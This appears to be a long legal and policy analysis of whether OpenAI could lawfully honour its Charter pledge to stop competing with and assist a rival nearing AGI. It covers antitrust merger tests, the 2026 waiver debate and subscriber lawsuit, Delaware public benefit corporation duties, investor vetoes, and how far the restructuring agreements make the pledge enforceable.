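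The labs would find it hard to argue that AGI itself is a new product their deal made possible. A rival that meets the Charter's example trigger is already likely to succeed soon, apparently without OpenAI's help. The more certain OpenAI is that the clause applies, the weaker its claim that the rival needed the deal to build AGI. OpenAI would have to argue that the new product is a *safer* AGI, and then show that its help made the AGI safer.

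### If the two companies merged

When two companies merge, they stop competing because they become one. Courts judge mergers under section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, which bans acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition. Section 7 also covers purchases of assets, so it could apply if OpenAI sold its models or data centres outright. No acquisition is illegal per se under section 7, and courts always consider its likely effect on competition.

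Before merging, the companies would have to notify the FTC and the Justice Department under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act and wait 30 days. The Act applies to deals above a threshold that is adjusted each year (about $134 million in 2026), which any merger of frontier labs would exceed many times over. If officials ask for more information, the wait gets longer, and a contested merger of this size could easily take a year.

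Officials begin with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of concentration that adds up the squares of every firm's market share. It runs from near zero, in a market of many tiny firms, to 10,000 for a monopoly. In an invented market where four labs have shares of 35, 30, 20 and 15 per cent, the index is 1,225 + 900 + 400 + 225, or 2,750. If the labs with 30 and 20 per cent merge, the new company has 50 per cent and the index rises to 1,225 + 2,500 + 225, or 3,950. The increase of 1,200 is twice the product of the two merging shares.

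The government's 2023 Merger Guidelines, which FTC chair Andrew Ferguson kept in effect in February 2025, presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the index by more than 100 points and either leaves the index above 1,800 or gives the merged firm more than 30 per cent of the market. The hypothetical merger fails both tests by a wide margin. It would also fail the more lenient 2010 test, which set the limits at 200 and 2,500. A merger between any two of these four labs would fail, since even the smallest pair would add 600 points.

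Antitrust law allows a lab to leave the market on its own, because there is no agreement, although its exit also raises concentration. If the lab with 20 per cent closes and its customers divide among the other three in proportion to their size, the shares become 43.75, 37.5 and 18.75 per cent, and the index rises by some 920 points to about 3,670. That increase is roughly three-quarters of what the merger would cause.

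The companies could try to rebut the presumption by arguing, correctly, that shares of today's chatbot market are a poor guide to who will build AGI. But a government lawyer could reply that the proper market is the handful of labs able to build it, and that market may be even more concentrated. A company in serious financial trouble can sometimes argue that it would have closed anyway, but OpenAI could hardly argue this while it was still a strong competitor. The Supreme Court also held in *Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) that wider social benefits do not justify a merger that substantially lessens competition, so a safety defense would face much the same problem here as under section 1.

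### The European Union

European law makes the same distinction. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but not truly independent decisions. The prohibition applies to American labs because they have customers in Europe. Fines can reach 10 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover.

In a 2021 article on European rather than American law, Hua and Belfield analyze the clause at length, calling it the "Assist Clause". They see two separate risks, one in making the promise and one in carrying it out, but do not conclude that the clause is illegal.

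The promise becomes risky if other labs copy it. European regulators can treat a series of public announcements as a common understanding if each one makes competitors' future behaviour less uncertain, and in 2016 they raised this concern about shipping lines that had announced planned price increases. A lab may still adopt a similar clause on its own initiative. But Hua and Belfield warn OpenAI not to contact competitors to persuade them, because an agreement to make such promises could break the law immediately, even if the promises were never triggered. A pledge made by every leading lab would be the most useful for safety, but also the easiest to mistake for a cartel.

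Carrying out the promise is risky mainly because of its timing. Under the European guidelines that Hua and Belfield applied, joint research does the most harm to competition when both partners could have built the product alone, were fairly near to launching it, and had few serious competitors left. They therefore advise labs to cooperate early, but the clause takes effect only when the rival is close to AGI. The harm also depends on OpenAI's own position. Europe loses a weak competitor if OpenAI is years behind and a strong one if the two labs are nearly level, which is also when the race would be most dangerous.

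Europe automatically exempts some joint research. Companies that already compete qualify only if their combined share of the existing market is no more than 25 per cent, a limit the Commission kept when it replaced the regulation in 2023. Two leading labs would probably exceed it. They could still ask for an individual exemption, but they would have to prove that the benefits came from the agreement, that customers would share in them, and that nothing less restrictive, such as more auditing, would have worked. Hua and Belfield doubt that labs could easily prove that the benefits came from the agreement. Regulators generally assume that competition improves products, so the labs would need evidence that it makes AI less safe. Hua and Belfield suggest that labs also cite ordinary cost savings, which are easier to measure.

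They advise using an outside body to check on a rival, because a lab that inspects a competitor's systems itself will learn the competitor's secrets. The independent assessor in the sample agreement would fill this role.

In July 2021, a few months after their article, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. It might count in the labs' favour that they would be trying to make their products safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement made theirs dirtier. But the case leaves little doubt that an agreement to hold back technical progress can be a cartel in Europe, even without price fixing.

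### Lawful routes in the United States

Labs that want to cooperate have several ways to reduce the antitrust risk. Miller, a lawyer, argues in the Law360 article *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room for joint safety work than talk of a waiver suggests. That seems right for safety work, but the charter clause would also require OpenAI to stop competing with its rival.

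#### Research joint ventures

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects competitors who do research together. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, anyone who later sues them successfully can recover only actual losses instead of the usual triple damages. According to the Mercatus Center, the rationale is that companies left to themselves do too little research, because it also benefits people other than the company that pays for it.

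This would suit much of the help OpenAI might give, such as joint work on testing or on detecting deception in models, but not the promise to stop competing. The statute excludes agreements that restrict a member's *other* research, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to protect confidential information the members have shared. A halt to all of OpenAI's frontier training goes well beyond that. The notification is also public and names the parties, so the companies could not use it secretly.

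#### Business review letters

A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it intends to sue. The department replies with a business review letter, and the FTC issues similar advisory opinions. A favourable letter would greatly reassure a nervous board, but it would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The department can also change its position, as it did in 2020 when it revised a 2015 letter to the engineering association IEEE about patent licensing.

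OpenAI could not get a letter about the clause in general, because the department reviews only concrete proposals. It would need a rival and a draft agreement, so the two companies would already be discussing the plan they were worried about before they could request a review. They could reduce the risk by negotiating through outside lawyers and agreeing that nothing takes effect before the letter arrives. But the clause is meant for a situation in which time is short, and a slow reply would use up some of that time.

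Labs currently have no official general guidelines on collaboration between competitors to rely on. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the last version, which dates from 2000, in December 2024. They are now rewriting it, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

#### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

The strongest existing protection is section 708 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president organise industry for national defence. The government can invite competitors to make a "voluntary agreement", and a company that keeps to its terms has a defence against antitrust suits, including private ones. In an emergency, the company may also have a defence if carrying out the agreement makes it break other contracts, which could matter to a lab with large commitments to customers and suppliers. In 2020 the federal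 disaster agency, FEMA, used section 708 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic.

In principle, section 708 could cover both the pledge to stop competing and the pledge to assist. But the labs can't start the process by themselves, because the government must first find a threat to national defence and the attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition would do. Officials also take part in the meetings and monitor the results. An administration might well do all this if it thought a careless race endangered the country, but it would have no reason to help the strongest American lab stop competing if it mainly wanted American labs to go faster than Chinese ones.

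### The argument over a waiver in 2026

These questions were mostly academic until June 2026, when Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in AI development. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. In a remark that Lawfare quotes, Anthropic had already asked for clarity on whether and how labs could legally collaborate on safety standards.

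In his 12 September essay calling for a slowdown, Amodei wrote that it would help if the government mediated between the labs, or at least issued a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman agreed about the slowdown but not about the waiver. OpenAI did not think it needed "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" to begin, according to the Associated Press (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

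Both could be right, because they may have had different things in mind. Labs can lawfully share jailbreaks, open themselves to outside evaluators and write common safety tests, and they already do some of this. They need the waiver if they want to agree on how fast to develop AI. OpenAI would also need it to agree to stop competing, and a waiver for "conversations" might not be enough, since it would protect the talks but not necessarily any resulting deal.

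Washington was mostly hostile to an exemption. Some senators tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Semafor's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let companies this powerful collaborate under an exemption. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that asked for both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The administration went further and called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep new competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. It understood the companies to be seeking a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, which goes well beyond Amodei's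 narrow waiver.

Critics outside government were also harsh. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed a different structure for safety talks. Some of this suspicion is reasonable, since the leading labs would gain commercially from any agreement that froze their lead. It applies less to the stop-and-assist clause, because OpenAI would be giving up its position. But the rival would still gain a great deal, and an exemption broad enough to cover the clause could easily protect deals made for worse motives.

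### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. Their only claim in *Buist v. Anthropic* is that the four companies violated section 1 by agreeing to improve their products more slowly. The plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction on behalf of subscribers across the country.

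The plaintiffs rely on executives' statements and press reports, and have no leaked emails. They allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and they treat Amodei's essay as the offer. Elon Musk, who has his own antitrust claims against OpenAI, replied that "Dario is right", and Altman committed OpenAI to the first step of Amodei's plan. The plaintiffs also allege that company representatives had been meeting regularly since July.

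*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for a waiver as a sign that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for one as a sign of intent. A company that asks whether its plan is legal may therefore be supplying evidence against itself, though a confidential question to a lawyer carries much less risk than a public essay.

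The plaintiffs object only to an agreement, not to a company that slows down by itself or to companies that ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. Their case that there was one looks uneven. A court could at least call Altman's commitment to a specific step an acceptance, while Musk's three words could be no more than an opinion about an essay.

Proving a loss will be harder. Subscription prices have not risen, so the plaintiffs argue that subscribers are paying the same price for models that improve more slowly than they would have under competition. According to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, the plaintiffs concede in their complaint that the effect has not yet shown up in products, because development takes months. With new frontier models appearing throughout the autumn, a judge may doubt that there is a slowdown.

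An agreement under the clause would be easier to challenge in court. The plaintiffs would have a signed document instead of a string of posts, and the loss of a leading competitor would be obvious. The damages could also be large. If ten million subscribers each lost $2 of value a month for a year, the damages would be $240 million, which would triple to $720 million. Each member of an unlawful agreement is liable for the whole amount, so OpenAI could have to pay for overcharges by the rival it had helped, after giving up much of its own income.

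The court has not tested any of this. When Levine last updated his account, on 3 October, the companies had received the complaint but not answered it, and the court had not certified a class of subscribers. The companies' answers were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is set for 23 December 2026.

### What antitrust experts advised

In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts whether competing AI firms that agree to slow down for safety's sake need special protection. The Chamber is a business lobby and published the answers without names or numbers, so they show a range of opinion but are not a poll. Most contributors opposed a formal exemption but thought agency guidance would be useful. Several recommended business review letters, and one wanted the agencies to answer promptly.

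Contributors disagreed about how well existing antitrust law handles safety concerns. One thought ordinary rule-of-reason analysis could handle legitimate cooperation, but pointed out that industries have often used safety as a cover for standards that shut out competitors. Another objected to weighing safety against competition at all. That contributor thought the *Professional Engineers* ruling arguably forbids it, and feared that people would soon seek the same treatment for other social goals. At least one was willing to consider an exemption for explicit coordination.

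The Chamber asked about firms that slow down or coordinate their releases and then keep competing. OpenAI's clause goes much further by committing it to stop competing, so experts who are wary of an exemption for a slowdown would presumably be warier of one for this. A contributor who wanted no exemption suggested that a standard-setting body could handle safety within current law. The Standards Authority that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning might do that for testing and incident reports, but it could not tell a member to leave the market without legal risk.

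## What directors owe investors, and what investors can block

Even an agreement that satisfied the antitrust authorities would cost OpenAI's investors a lot of money. OpenAI's directors would not necessarily break the law by signing one. Company directors usually have to look after shareholders, but OpenAI had none when it made the promise, and its directors today have more freedom than those of an ordinary company. Investors could obstruct the clause mainly through their votes and OpenAI's need for their money.

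### Before 2025, the mission came first

As a nonprofit, OpenAI had donors but no investors. *The Punctilio of Humanity* (Latsonas, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's certificate of incorporation described it as "not organized for the private gain of any person". In 2017 Altman said "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". On the day the Charter came out, the board could have stopped all of OpenAI's research without having to justify lost profits.

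Assisting a rival might have been harder to justify. The certificate also barred the nonprofit from letting its income or assets benefit any private person. Directors who gave software to a commercial rival would probably have had to show that the gift served the charity's purpose and that any profit to the rival's owners was incidental. A gift to a university project would have been much easier to justify.

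OpenAI announced that all investors and employees in its 2019 capped-profit company signed agreements putting the Charter first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake". Only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. In its operating agreement, the company later advised investors to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". That agreement also gave the mission legal priority over everything else, as Not For Private Gain pointed out when OpenAI proposed to change the structure.

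This was probably the clause's strongest legal position, because the investors had agreed in writing that the Charter, which contained the clause, came before their returns. A board that stopped competing and lent its researchers to a rival would have been acting on terms the investors had accepted.

Investors still had a lot of influence. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, wrote in July 2019 that the cap on profits was "larger than 90% of public companies", so investors had plenty to lose. In February 2021 Altman told Microsoft he wanted "to make you all a bunch of money as quickly as we can". By 2022 the goal people at OpenAI cited most was $100 million in revenue, which Altman said Microsoft's leaders wanted to see before investing as much as $10 billion more. GeekWire found these remarks in exhibits from Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk's side chose the exhibits to support its case, but they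 are still good evidence that OpenAI was trying hard to please an investor that had no formal claim to priority.

### Microsoft's veto over mergers

In 2019 OpenAI also gave Microsoft the power to block it from any merger, which conflicted with what OpenAI had told other investors. According to the New Yorker, Amodei's top safety demand in the negotiations was to preserve the charter clause, and Altman agreed. In June, with the deal almost done, Amodei found a new provision that gave Microsoft this power. He recalled that "eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed."

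When Amodei raised this with Altman, Altman said there was no such provision. Amodei showed him the text and read it aloud, and eventually had a colleague tell Altman it was there. The reporters wrote that Altman doesn't remember this. *OpenAI #16*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the reporters' account but changes this to "claims he does not remember".

Court documents support Amodei's account of the provision. According to GeekWire, an internal OpenAI memo from the same month describes Microsoft's approval rights over "Major Decisions", including changes to the company's structure and any merger or dissolution. These decisions needed the consent of limited partners who had contributed a majority of the money. Microsoft's $1 billion was 85 per cent of the total, so it could block a merger even if every other limited partner supported it. The memo doesn't show what Altman knew or said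 when Amodei confronted him.

Amodei's "eighty per cent" seems too high, because the Charter promised assistance to a rival, and OpenAI could apparently still have halted training, shared research or lent staff without Microsoft's approval. But three months before the Charter, OpenAI had told prospective investors that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation even if they got nothing. It later gave Microsoft, its largest investor, the power to block such a merger.

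Microsoft's approval rights mattered again in 2025, when OpenAI wanted to become a PBC. Michael Wetter, a Microsoft executive, testified that Microsoft had no board seat and "zero voting rights", but that its approval rights covered the conversion. OpenAI was in a hurry because a funding round led by SoftBank depended on OpenAI converting by the end of the year. Microsoft ended up with about 27 per cent of the new company and a promise that OpenAI would buy $250 billion of its cloud services. In return, it gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's new cloud work. If OpenAI had needed permission to merge with a rival two years from AGI, it would have been in at least as much of a hurry, and Microsoft could have asked for a lot in return for its approval.

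It is unclear whether the merger veto survived the conversion. The old right belonged to partners in a company that no longer exists in that form, so it probably did not carry over automatically, but OpenAI and Microsoft could have written a similar right into a new contract. Microsoft can also vote as a large stockholder. Its licence to OpenAI's technology runs through 2032, so until then OpenAI would need Microsoft's agreement to offer a rival exclusive use of that technology.

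### What directors of a PBC owe

Section 365 of Delaware's corporation law (Delaware Code, *Duties of directors*, 2024) requires PBC directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation. OpenAI's named benefit is its mission. The section doesn't rank the three interests, so the directors can't ignore investors, but they can accept a loss for the sake of the mission.

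Section 365 also gives directors a safe harbour, which means a court will treat them as having done their duty to stockholders if their decision meets certain conditions. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the decision must be informed, disinterested, and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition is easy to meet, because a decision fails it only if no sensible person would support it.

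#### The first court ruling

Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears most big American company disputes, first applied the safe harbour to a change of control in July 2026. MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students, had run short of cash. Two of its lenders offered $20 million in return for the right to convert about $109 million of debt into shares. The final price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in the last funding round, in 2021. The deal would raise the lenders' holding from about 25 to 85 per cent. Holders of more than half the shares objected and asked for a vote. A committee of three independent directors, with its own lawyers and financial adviser, approved the deal without a vote.

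Under *Revlon* (1986), directors of an ordinary company who sell control must seek the best price reasonably available. In *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), Vice Chancellor Cook ruled that directors of a public benefit corporation have no such duty, because they have to balance price against other things. He dismissed the suit because the safe harbour protected the committee. He left open whether courts should look more closely at such deals than the safe harbour requires, but suggested that the committee's process would have passed that closer test too, according to *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026).

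The ruling would help an OpenAI board that accepted a low price from a rival or lent it computers for free. But it is a single trial-court decision about a company that badly needed money. MPower's directors could say they were rescuing their business, while OpenAI's would be weakening theirs. A stockholder would surely argue that no sensible person gives a competitor valuable help for free.

The Charter is a good answer to that argument because OpenAI has published the promise since 2018, and Delaware News (2025) lists the PBC's use of the Charter's principles among the conditions of the restructuring. It would be odd for a court to find that no sensible person could approve of something the company had openly promised to do. This answer is stronger for a two-year loan of computers than for handing over the whole business.

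#### Are OpenAI's directors disinterested?

The "disinterested" condition could cause more trouble. Under section 365, owning the PBC's stock doesn't normally disqualify a director on its own. But Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of the Foundation's ten directors in September as having commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Most of those ties give the directors a reason to keep OpenAI competing, so they would cast more doubt on the directors' disinterest if the board refused to honour the clause than if it honoured it.

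An investor who objected to OpenAI's decision to stop competing would probably point out that the PBC's nine known directors all sit on the Foundation's board as well. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a person who is a director of two companies owes undivided loyalty to each. MPower could form a committee of directors with no other loyalties, but OpenAI would have to appoint new directors to do so.

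The directors could reply that the two organisations have the same mission and that pursuing it is part of their job at the PBC. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General supports them, since it requires anyone who serves on both boards to take yearly training meant to ensure that they serve the mission and not "private or other interests". This seems a decent reply, but no court has considered it.

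### Do duties to investors forbid standing aside?

Directors' duties to investors do not forbid them to stop competing with a rival and assist it. In an ordinary business decision, the safe harbour would probably protect directors who had studied the rival carefully and had no improper interest, whether they stood aside or refused. The balancing rule gives the board a choice, so a director who says the law forbids standing aside is probably expressing a preference.

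It is unsettled whether the decision would count as a safety and security issue. If it did, the directors would have to consider only the mission, under a provision that the attorneys general required OpenAI to put in its certificate of incorporation. An investor would then have little basis for complaining that the directors had ignored the share price, and a director who wanted to keep racing because of the share price would be at fault.

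So the mission-only rule would protect directors who invoke the clause and also remove the most obvious reason for refusing, which is that investors would lose money. A director who honestly believed that standing aside was better for humanity could not lawfully vote against it. But it would be hard for an outsider to tell whether a director who voted no was thinking of humanity or of the share price.

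### Who would have to consent

The mission-only rule applies to directors, but stockholders may still vote for whatever makes them the most money. This matters most for a merger, as the table shows. The table assumes that the merger would have served the nonprofit's charitable purpose.

| Structure | What directors must put first | Who could stop OpenAI's frontier training | Who must agree to a merger |
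|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015–2019 | The mission | The board | The board |
| Capped-profit company, 2019–2025 | The mission | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board and Microsoft |
| PBC, ordinary decision | Nothing; they balance | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, stockholders and the Foundation |
| PBC, safety decision | The mission | The PBC's board | The PBC's board, stockholders and the Foundation |

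Delaware law generally requires a company's board, and then a majority of the shares entitled to vote, to approve a merger or a sale of substantially all of the company's assets. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval for a merger or for "any sale of material assets", which could be much less than the whole business. The Foundation has this right because it owns the PBC's Class N stock, a special class that also carries the power to appoint directors. Before the Foundation consents to a change of control, it must give the California Attorney General at least 21 days' notice, and the attorney general can hire experts to review the deal at the Foundation's expense.

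When the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26 per cent of the PBC and Microsoft about 27 per cent. Latsonas reports that employees, former employees and other investors owned the remaining 47 per cent. OpenAI then raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If it issued new shares for all of that money, the Foundation's stake fell to about 22.3 per cent and Microsoft's to about 23.1 per cent.

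If every share carries one vote and the Foundation supports a merger, the Foundation needs another 27.7 per cent of the vote to reach a majority. Microsoft could supply most of that. If Microsoft votes no, the Foundation needs the votes of just over half the remaining shares. Microsoft could therefore make a merger difficult even if its old veto is gone.

Most of the other help OpenAI might give needs no stockholder vote. Management and the board can stop training, share safety research or lend staff and computers. The Foundation's consent right covers a "sale" of material assets, so the PBC could argue that it can lend a rival computers or give it software for free without consent. That would be strange, since a gift leaves the company with less than a sale does, and a careful board would ask the Foundation anyway. The sample agreement, which includes a loan of computing capacity, would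 need consent from far fewer people than a merger would.

#### Removing directors

Investors who can't vote on a decision can try to remove the directors who made it. Stockholders can remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote, but shareholders other than the Foundation can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025).

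The vote would be hard to win. If the Foundation opposed it, investors would need nearly 86 per cent of all the other shares. They would need Microsoft's support, because the remaining shareholders hold only about 55 per cent of the total. Even with Microsoft, they would need four-fifths of the rest. If they won, the Foundation would choose the replacements, and it could appoint three people with the same views as the directors who were removed.

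Removal could still matter in a close decision. Suppose the board voted five to four to stand aside and stockholders removed three of the five. That would leave two directors in favour and four against, and the four could reverse the decision if the Foundation was slow to fill the seats. The threat of removal might also influence an undecided director.

In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights would survive the company's planned share offering. New investors couldn't remove the rights on their own, because the Foundation would have to approve any amendment that disproportionately harmed those rights, after 21 days' notice. But OpenAI needs the offering to go well, and buyers might pay more for a company whose controlling charity had fewer powers.

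### The need for cash

OpenAI could honour the clause lawfully and still run out of money. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reported in June 2026 that the company had taken the first formal step towards an initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. By December it had delayed the IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and was seeking up to $20 billion from private investors at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In September it had hoped to raise $30 billion at $1.4 trillion or more, but investors were less interested than it expected.

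OpenAI's sales have also stopped growing, at least for now. Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier and 20 per cent below the company's hopes (Landymore, *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, 2026). Its operating loss in the previous quarter was $13.5 billion, and at that rate $20 billion would last about four and a half months. OpenAI reportedly wants its employees to focus on short-term revenue before the IPO instead of gaining users (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO*, 2026).

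OpenAI would find it very hard to announce that it would stop competing. Ending frontier training would save money, but the company has promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and another $38 billion from Amazon over seven years. Together, these commitments are nearly six times its annualised revenue. Investors who were already hesitating would be unlikely to fund them if OpenAI had stopped building better models.

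The Charter does not require the assistance to be free, so OpenAI could ease the problem by charging the rival for it. Anthropic already pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computers, so a qualifying rival might well pay a market price for OpenAI's spare capacity. A paid lease would be much easier to defend to stockholders than a gift, though it wouldn't replace the value they had expected from AGI.

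#### Employees with shares

OpenAI's employees are also investors, and the company can't assist a rival without them. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board fired Altman, which it had full legal authority to do without consulting investors. Many employees told him they would resign. Microsoft prepared a subsidiary to hire them and estimated that matching their pay and unvested shares would cost about $25 billion. Altman returned to OpenAI within five days.

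The board was not trying to invoke the clause when it fired Altman, and many employees were probably defending him more than their shares. But the episode shows that a board's legal authority is of little use if the staff can leave together. A board that invoked the clause would be asking employees to accept a fall in the value of their shares while other labs offered them jobs. OpenAI might have to pay people to stay when it had less money to do so.

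### What the IPO will tell investors

Investors in the capped-profit company signed agreements that put the Charter first. People who buy shares on a stock exchange sign no such agreement, so they depend on the prospectus to learn about the clause. OpenAI's draft prospectus is confidential, so outsiders don't know whether it mentions the clause.

American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe its material risks. OpenAI's standing promise to give up its most important work under vague conditions looks like such a risk. OpenAI may not want to draw attention to the promise when investors are already nervous, but a clear warning would help later directors, who could say that everyone who bought the shares knew about it, much as the investors of 2019 did.

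Leaving the clause out of the prospectus would make it harder to use. If OpenAI later acted on it, stockholders who lost money could say the company had misled them, which gives directors another reason not to keep the promise. The omission would also be fairly strong evidence that OpenAI no longer takes the promise seriously, because its lawyers will presumably review every other commitment of this size. Investors may therefore learn more about the company's view of the clause from the prospectus than from anything it has published since 2018.

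### The Foundation's stake

The Foundation is supposed to serve only the mission, but it has more to lose than almost any investor. Its original 26 per cent stake would be worth about $221 billion at the March valuation of $852 billion, or about $190 billion after allowing for dilution in that round. If standing aside halved the company's value, the Foundation would lose about $95 billion at that valuation, or nearly $140 billion at the $1.25 trillion that OpenAI is now asking for.

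The Foundation also has a warrant, a right to receive more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years of the restructuring. OpenAI was worth $500 billion then, so it would have to reach about $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. That could happen if OpenAI built and sold AGI, but probably not if it helped a rival do so. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant could give the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

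These sums look less decisive given the Foundation's purpose. It has promised to spend $25 billion on health and on making society resilient to AI, and half of its present stake is worth almost four times that. In March it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, it would take 95 years to give away the $95 billion it might lose.

The possible benefit is also very large. The world economy produces more than $110 trillion a year, a thousand times what the Foundation would lose on the undiluted figure. If a good outcome from AGI is worth even one year of that output, standing aside would only need to raise the chance of that outcome by a tenth of a percentage point to make up for the loss. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely, and helping the wrong rival could lower them. But a director who opposed the clause to protect the Foundation's grants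 would have to believe that the clause made almost no difference to safety.

The Foundation could reduce this conflict before any rival qualifies by selling some of its ordinary shares. It would keep its power to appoint PBC directors, which comes from its Class N stock. If it sold half its stake in the IPO and put the money elsewhere, halving OpenAI's value would cost it about $47 billion instead of $95 billion. But it would have fewer votes to protect directors from removal. To dismiss a director against the Foundation's wishes, investors would need 75 per cent of the other shares, down from 86 per cent.

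## Whether the clause binds OpenAI and who could enforce it

OpenAI's directors would have a good legal defence if they honoured the clause. Forcing them to do so would be much harder, because the clause is on OpenAI's website, not in the document that governs its directors.

### Two documents called a charter

The stop-and-assist clause is in the OpenAI Charter, which is separate from the certificate of incorporation that OpenAI filed in Delaware for the new PBC on 28 October 2025. American lawyers often call a certificate of incorporation a "charter", and Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* used the word that way when it reported that some of the protections from the restructuring were "enshrined in the charter" of the PBC. According to Not For Private Gain's assessment of November 2025, the clause would have to be in the certificate to bind the PBC legally, and it isn't. The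 certificate does contain the mission and the rule that directors consider only the mission on safety and security issues.

OpenAI could have put the clause in its certificate of incorporation, where Delaware law allows almost any lawful rule about how directors run the company. In May 2025, Not For Private Gain asked the attorneys general to require a certificate under which directors owed their primary duty to the mission and the Charter. This would have preserved the contractual force the Charter had under the capped-profit company's operating agreement and lost when the company became a public benefit corporation.

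### What the California memorandum requires

Any remaining basis for enforcing the clause is mostly in the restructuring agreements. OpenAI's nonprofit and California's attorney general signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) the day before the restructuring closed. Seven of its 28 paragraphs bear on the clause.

| Paragraph | What the two sides agreed | Consequence for the clause |
|---|---|---|
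| 3 | The PBC has the same mission as the nonprofit | The mission is protected, but this paragraph leaves out the Charter |
| 4 | The PBC will publish the OpenAI Charter | This is the only paragraph that names the Charter |
| 7 | The nonprofit must approve changes to the PBC's stated mission and its governance guidelines | OpenAI can change the Charter without this approval |
| 19 | The nonprofit gives 21 days' notice before consenting to a new mission or to certain changes in the "PBC Delaware charter" | OpenAI need not give notice of a change to the OpenAI Charter |
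| 24 | The Superior Court in San Francisco resolves disputes | OpenAI cannot contest that court's jurisdiction |
| 25 | The memorandum contains all the agreed terms | Outside statements cannot easily add a duty to follow the clause |
| 27 | Only both sides together can end the memorandum, in writing | OpenAI cannot withdraw from it alone |

Paragraph 19 requires OpenAI to warn the attorney general only before changing its certificate, which the paragraph calls the "Delaware charter." The clause is in the OpenAI Charter, a different document despite the similar name, so OpenAI doesn't have to give that warning before deleting it.

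Paragraph 4 still gives the clause some protection. The PBC has to publish the Charter "as published at" its web address, which most naturally means the October 2025 text. The paragraph would have almost no effect if, as OpenAI could argue, it allowed OpenAI to edit the page and publish the edited version, because OpenAI could then replace the whole Charter with a single sentence. If OpenAI removed the clause, the attorney general would have a simple case for restoring it.

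The memorandum names only the nonprofit and the attorney general as parties, although the PBC is the company that would have to stop competing. An attorney general who went to court would therefore probably sue the nonprofit for failing to make the PBC comply. The attorney general might also add the PBC as a defendant, on the ground that the nonprofit signed for its subsidiaries too.

### Delaware's wording

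Delaware's attorney general issued a Statement of No Objection. Not For Private Gain treats the statement's third paragraph as the counterpart of California's fourth and quotes the same words from both, about the principles the PBC "will use to execute" its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's press release is stronger because it lists "the PBC using the principles" in the Charter among OpenAI's commitments and does not mention publishing the principles.

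An attorney in the Delaware office told the Financial Times that the Charter was "one of the key concessions that we got". A press release and a remark to a newspaper are good evidence of what Delaware thought it was getting, but they don't amend a legal document. It is also less clear in Delaware that there was a contract at all, because a statement of no objection is formally one official's decision. *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025), from the Delaware Governor's Office, used the words "settlement" and "agreement", which would help a lawyer argue that OpenAI's commitments were part of a bargain.

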